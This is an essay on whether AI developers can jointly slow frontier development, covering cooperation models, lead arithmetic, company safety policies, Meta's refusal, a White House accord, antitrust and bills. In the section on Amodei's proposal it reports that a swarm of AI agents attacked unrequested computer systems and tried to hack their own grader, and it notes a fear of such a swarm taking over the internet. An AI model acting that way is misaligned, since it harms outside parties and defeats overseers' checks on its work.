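Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, explain these effects with an evolutionary model much like the one by LaCroix and Mohseni, in which randomly formed groups with too few cooperators risk losing everything. Cooperating pays on average when

chance of being the decisive cooperator × risk of loss > cost of cooperating,

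with the cost measured as a share of what each player starts with. In one of their examples, groups of six need three cooperators, and cooperating costs 10%. The table shows what follows from their payoffs in a large population that copies success.

| Risk of loss | Share of cooperators needed at the start | Share at which cooperation settles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 74% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
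| 25% | Cooperation always dies out | None |

Cooperation never becomes universal, because once a group has more cooperators than it needs, each of them has a reason to stop. When the required number of cooperators is higher, cooperation is harder to start but settles at a higher level. In smaller populations, a few random changes of behaviour can be enough to start it. In LaCroix and Mohseni's version, players respond to the risk they perceive, so a real danger that developers underestimate won't produce restraint.

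Small groups help cooperation because each member's choice is more likely to decide whether the group succeeds. If half the population cooperates, a member of a group of four that needs two cooperators is decisive 37.5% of the time. In a group of 24 that needs 12, the figure is 16%. Santos and Pacheco therefore suggest that several regional climate agreements might work better than one global summit.

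Even so, everyone may refuse to cooperate. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) models how risk and the cost of cooperating change with the level of cooperation. Cooperation can survive at low risk if its cost is very low, but a population can always end up with everyone free-riding and the highest possible risk.

Each group in Santos and Pacheco's model also faces its own risk of disaster, and a group that avoids disaster sets an example for others. But if three AI companies kept an agreement on a testing rule and a fourth caused a disaster that harmed all of them, the three would have no success for others to copy.

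### How long a lead lasts

Developers that can't stop a refuser may still stay ahead of it for a while. Suppose they are six months ahead and move at three quarters of the refuser's pace. They lose a quarter of a month every month, so the refuser catches up after 24 months. In general,

months until the refuser catches up = lead in months / (1 − relative pace).

| Pace compared with the refuser's | Months until it catches up | Progress in that time, in months at the refuser's pace | Extra time gained |
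|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 75% | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 0% | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A developer with a six-month lead can delay by up to six months without falling behind. It can use that time gradually or all at once. Slowing down more makes the lead run out sooner but doesn't change the total delay.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made essentially this argument about countries in September 2026. According to Berkowitz, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more than that, Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead. Critics including the former Trump official David Sacks argued that any slowdown lets such adversaries catch up. The arithmetic supports Amodei's version, since a developer with a six-month lead could move at 90%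 of its rival's pace for five years before losing that lead.

A short lead gives the leading developers little time to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A six-month lead provides only part of that time. To gain the rest, the leaders would need a longer lead, or followers that also slowed down. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the same concern about losing ground to authoritarian regimes, but argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference.

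### When followers slow down too

Followers that learn from the leaders' research or models will slow down when the leaders do. If half of a follower's progress comes from the leaders' work and the leaders cut their pace by a quarter, the follower's pace falls by an eighth. The table shows the result for the same six-month lead, assuming both moved at the same pace before the cut.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leaders | Months until it catches up | Extra time gained |
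|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 6 |
| Half | 48 | 12 |
| Three quarters | 96 | 24 |

If followers depend enough on the leaders' work, a six-month lead could therefore provide Amodei's extra year or two. These figures are optimistic, though. A follower six months behind still has six months of the leaders' earlier work to copy, so their slowdown takes time to affect it. It might also respond by investing more in its own research. As it catches up, it has less to copy and must rely more on that research anyway.

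A developer with more computing power than its followers might also progress faster at full speed. If its full speed were a third higher than theirs, it could slow down by a quarter and keep its whole lead indefinitely. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

Safety may depend most on who first reaches a dangerous level of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. Suppose the leaders would reach such a level in 12 months at full speed, and an independent developer that refuses to slow down would reach it in 18. At three quarters speed, the leaders would take 16 months and still be first. At half speed, they would take 24 months, and the independent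 developer, the least careful of them, would get there first.

The refuser reaches the dangerous level after 18 months in every case, so the leaders have to choose how to use their six months. They can spend them making their own models safer before reaching that level, or they can reach it early and use their models to prepare defences, for example by repairing security flaws that the refuser's model could exploit. Each month they spend on making their models safer leaves one month less for preparing defences.

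## What has happened in the AI industry since 2023

AI companies began to put safety norms in writing in 2023. That July, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House to test new models for security risks before release. In September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies over the next eight months.

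At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and, as Total Telecom reported, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also signed. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations had joined by February 2025.

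Nobody could fine a company for breaking these commitments, and each company judged for itself which risks it could mitigate. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a company that ignored its promise from one that thought its safeguards were good enough.

### Clauses about rivals

Some companies have set out in advance how they could change their safety policies in response to a rival that refuses to adopt similar safeguards. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival.

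Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar footnote. Its reasoning was that once a rival was operating without safeguards, Anthropic would add little to the world's risk by lowering its own. Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they may protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

Players in the public goods experiments mostly responded to what the others did on average. A company using OpenAI's clause would respond to the least careful developer, so if four companies had such a clause, a single refuser could release all four from their usual requirements. But the clause would not let any of the four lower its safeguards to the refuser's level. It also permits an adjustment without requiring one, so a company that valued its safeguards for other reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, could keep them.

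### Meta and the European code

In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with its AI Act. Meta declined to sign on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the act required. Other companies then had to decide whether to sign a code that a large rival had rejected. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

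OpenAI had already said that it would sign. Three days after Meta refused, Anthropic announced that it would sign, and Google followed on 30 July. Meta's refusal therefore did not start a retreat, but Meta also had little to gain by refusing. The AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs, so it avoided only the code's particular procedures. That gave its rivals little reason to follow.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge to stop

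Anthropic weakened a safety commitment in February 2026 and cited its competitors as part of the reason. Its scaling policy had required it to stop training a model that reached a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reported that the company had replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

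This resembles unravelling more closely than anything else in the record, since a company gave up a burdensome promise partly because others were not bound by it. But Anthropic blamed competitors in general, and there is no sign that any single refuser was decisive. The pledge had also become more burdensome, because a promise to stop at a threshold doesn't constrain a company until its models come close to it. Anthropic might have dropped the rule for that reason even if its rivals had been more careful.

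By June, Anthropic was arguing that a pause by one lab would do little except change who led the field. Quartz (2026) reported that the company thought a credible slowdown needed several leading labs in more than one country, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". On this account, a company that secretly continues training threatens a slowdown more than one that openly refuses to stop.

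### The proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry slow down. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things changed his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was just as misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) but more capable could take over the entire internet.

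The plan has three steps, each of which depends on more people than the one before:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law gets in the way.
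3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The order makes sense if distrust is the main obstacle, because evaluators inside the companies could later confirm that everyone was keeping to an agreed pace. The evaluators would be less useful against a company that had never agreed to a pace.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon said they supported the proposal, but none of them specified by what date or by how much their companies would slow down. The second step, which would create a common norm about speed, has still not happened.

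### Why Meta and Nvidia refused

Mark Zuckerberg rejected the proposal on 15 September. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, report several arguments from his post:

- People won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so labs already have a strong incentive to align their models with users.
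- Companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.
- Every lab is able to move at whatever pace it needs to train its models safely, and is responsible for doing so.
- Meta had delayed its own AI agent, Muse, for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote.
- One of the best ways to keep AI development safe is to spend most of a company's computing power on serving people, as he said Meta was doing, and not on racing to build AI that improves itself.

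Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued much the same at a conference that day. He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one and saw no need for new laws or an industry-wide slowdown.

If Zuckerberg's account of Muse is right, Meta resembles the independent safe developer in Han and colleagues' model of voluntary agreements, which works safely without signing one. Outsiders have only Meta's word for the length of the delay and the reasons for it, though they also depend largely on Anthropic's word for Anthropic's delays.

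Zuckerberg's argument about customers works best for failures that customers notice. If an agent ignores its instructions and books the wrong flight, the user will switch products. The agents in Amodei's example attacked outsiders, who could sue, but a court can award damages only after the harm, and only if the company can still pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's reply that liability is necessary but not enough, and agrees because "the incentives do not line up".

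There is also little evidence that customers punish a company for refusing to slow down. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Muse still rose to the top of Apple's App Store that month.

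### Did one refusal end pacing?

On 12 October Meta released two more powerful models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that they matched or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a range of tests that Meta published. Meta also said it had strengthened its safeguards against cyber and biological misuse.

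The next day, Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta's refusal could mean no slowdown at all. Forlini quoted a social media user as saying that "one defection breaks the entire strategy", since everyone else must then accelerate or fall behind. Forlini also called Meta the weakest link, whose pace determines how effective a slowdown can be.

The first claim is that Meta's rivals will speed up. The second could be true even if they all slowed down, because Meta would still reach dangerous capabilities at its own speed. The release of Muse Wonder strengthened the second claim. While Meta was behind, the leaders could have slowed down until it caught up, but now they have no lead left. To stay level, Meta planned to invest $145 billion in 2026, about twice as much as the year before.

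The first claim can be compared with what companies did in the following weeks.

| Date (2026) | Launches | Delays |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Meta launches Muse | Meta says it had held Muse back for several months |
| 29 September | OpenAI announces Dots and other agents | OpenAI postpones its stock market listing |
| 12 October | Meta releases Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | – |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | – |
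| By 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | – |
| 30 November | – | Anthropic reports that it has put off training its next model by at least six weeks |

OpenAI's Dots is the clearest response to Meta. Forlini writes that the success of Meta's Muse compelled OpenAI to unveil this rival product. But OpenAI was matching a popular app that Meta had launched before Amodei published his proposal, and OpenAI had probably started work on Dots even earlier. Ordinary competition for customers could have led to the same launch even if Zuckerberg had supported pacing.

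The November releases show that the supporters of pacing also kept competing. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. By this measure, public models were improving faster than before. This is weak evidence about decisions made since September, because companies release models months after they start training them. Amodei's proposal also never required companies to stop releasing models.

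OpenAI's record is mixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Altman postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A listing would have exposed OpenAI to more shareholder pressure, so the delay may make restraint easier later. However, it did not slow any model down, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. On the day of OpenAI's product launch, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

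Anthropic's delay is the best evidence against the prediction that everyone would have to accelerate. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed the start of training mainly to secure the model against theft and to improve its work on alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up half of its lead. It announced the delay seven weeks after Meta claimed to have reached the frontier.

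In this coverage, no leading lab names Meta as its reason for speeding up or relaxing a safeguard. But companies seldom admit this, and eleven weeks is a short time. We also can't observe how the other companies would have behaved if Meta had agreed, and they might have slowed down much more. The companies never adopted a common pace, so there was no pacing norm to unravel. Meta's refusal may have kept one from forming, though the law and the US government's position would have made it difficult to establish one anyway.

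### How much the voluntary steps slow things down

A delay can be expensive for a company and still do little to reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses an AI Futures Project model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the postponement, so they can use better methods when training starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

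Anthropic's other new measure, which it calls an experiment, may do more. After finishing a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The wait interrupts the use of AI to speed up AI development but doesn't keep the model from customers.

| Waiting period, if used throughout the period of rapid progress | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
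|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, with wide uncertainty. Amodei recommends legally requiring the longer period for all leading companies. A company that ignored this rule would move faster, and outsiders couldn't see the violation because the rule covers how employees use a model internally. The rule would therefore be very hard to enforce without evaluators inside the company.

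In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects voluntary steps to spread by a different route from the one in most race models, through a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract employees, customers and favourable coverage. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators is consistent with this, although the public pressure after its agents' attacks could also explain it.

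Amodei admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and even its best practices are far from adequate. Job candidates may also praise a safety practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false impression of what recruits care about.

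### An agreement that Meta helped to write

Two weeks after refusing to slow down, Zuckerberg signed a different safety agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September. He had reportedly drafted it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, first reported Zuckerberg's role. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the meeting and that Huang gathered support for it. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and President Trump also signed. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign.

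*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the Accord's main terms. Each company will set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to review the findings. The text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It contained no penalties and, at first, no dates.

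*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that came out of a meeting between officials and the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on its compliance. Meta accepted the same dates as the others. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

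Meta has therefore refused one norm and helped found another, and the two positions are consistent. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and to ensure that they do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. A company can satisfy an auditor on all of this while developing new models as fast as it likes, which is the division of responsibility that Zuckerberg defended.

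The Accord might help pacing or replace it. Auditors could make companies' conduct more visible, which any later agreement on speed would require. Even the most prominent opponents of a slowdown have accepted auditors. But companies that have signed a weak agreement may find it easier to resist a strong one. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the Accord a start, but only Amodei has said it should lead to limits on speed.

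As enforcement, it is closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care in its early years than to the nuclear operators' inspectors, although outside auditors are an improvement on self-assessment. It also has the backing of a federal task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It is still unclear what the task force would do to a company that failed an audit. The first real test will come in January, when it becomes known whether all six companies met the December deadline and what happens to any that did not.

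### When slowing down looks like a cartel

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could be seen as such an agreement. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. They did not sue Meta, which had refused to support a slowdown.

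Whatever its merits, the lawsuit makes it riskier to support restraint than to reject it. It also makes the evidence from the autumn harder to interpret, because if companies may not lawfully agree to slow down together, a lack of joint action doesn't show that they were unwilling. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks on safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

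The subscribers' suspicion also arises in politics. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Companies with large safety teams can afford testing and audits more easily than a newcomer. A limit on how fast everyone may improve would also preserve the current ranking, which would benefit the leaders more than a company that is still catching up, as Meta was in September.

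The objection is weaker against some measures than others. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier holds back the leader and lets followers catch up. Anthropic also delayed its own training with no assurance that anyone else would do the same. Fixed costs such as licences and compulsory audits are more likely to protect large companies, unless smaller developers are exempt. A proposal, or opposition to it, can also serve the interests of whoever makes it and still reduce the danger. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so it would probably lose sales in a slowdown.

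### Bills in Congress

Legislation could solve both the legal problem and the problem of a company that refuses to agree, because every company would have to comply. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

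| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The power to block a release is a much stronger deterrent than a modest fine, because a company that cannot sell its model loses most of the reward for finishing first. Blocking releases would have less effect on models that a company uses only to speed up its own research. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block internal use and training as well. Lifland agrees but expects bitter disputes over individual decisions, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature.

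The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposals. It would also let outsiders sue a developer whose agents harmed them, which would strengthen Zuckerberg's argument about liability. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and in September Amodei thought a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. None of the three proposals had become law by early December.

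### A penalty that followed restraint

Governments can also penalize companies for restraint. Anthropic had asked the US Defense Department for assurances that it would not use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security.

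People disagree about whether this was a punishment. The government argued that a company is a security risk, whatever its intentions, if it can still influence a model after the military has come to depend on it. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted that argument by two votes to one. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November and that Anthropic was asking the full court to rehear the case.

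If the California court is right, the case resembles the experiments in which players punished those who contributed most. If the appeals court is right, the government was protecting itself from an unreliable supplier and would have done so whatever the reason for the restrictions. Either way, other developers may conclude that a company can lose government business by limiting how its models may be used. The dispute was over the use of a model, not the pace of development, so it is weak evidence about how the government would treat a company that slowed down. The designation also did not ruin Anthropic, which completed its stock market debut in November.

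### Developers outside the agreements

All six companies in the Accord are American. Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but no Chinese developer has joined the Accord or the call for pacing. The American and Chinese governments have taken one small step, a White House move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could reduce misunderstandings but would not restrain anyone.

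Amodei wants to deal with Chinese developers partly by holding them back, so he supports keeping controls on exports to China. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei backs for this purpose, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If the controls work, American companies can slow down for longer without losing their lead. The controls also penalize refusers without their consent, which may make them less willing to negotiate.

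Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international agreement. He thinks American companies should resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as they can without losing. He expects that learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. If the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain is enough, an agreement among American companies could provide much of the time needed, and Meta's refusal to join is a serious obstacle. But if Lifland is right, such an agreement would not provide enough time without China, even if Meta joined.
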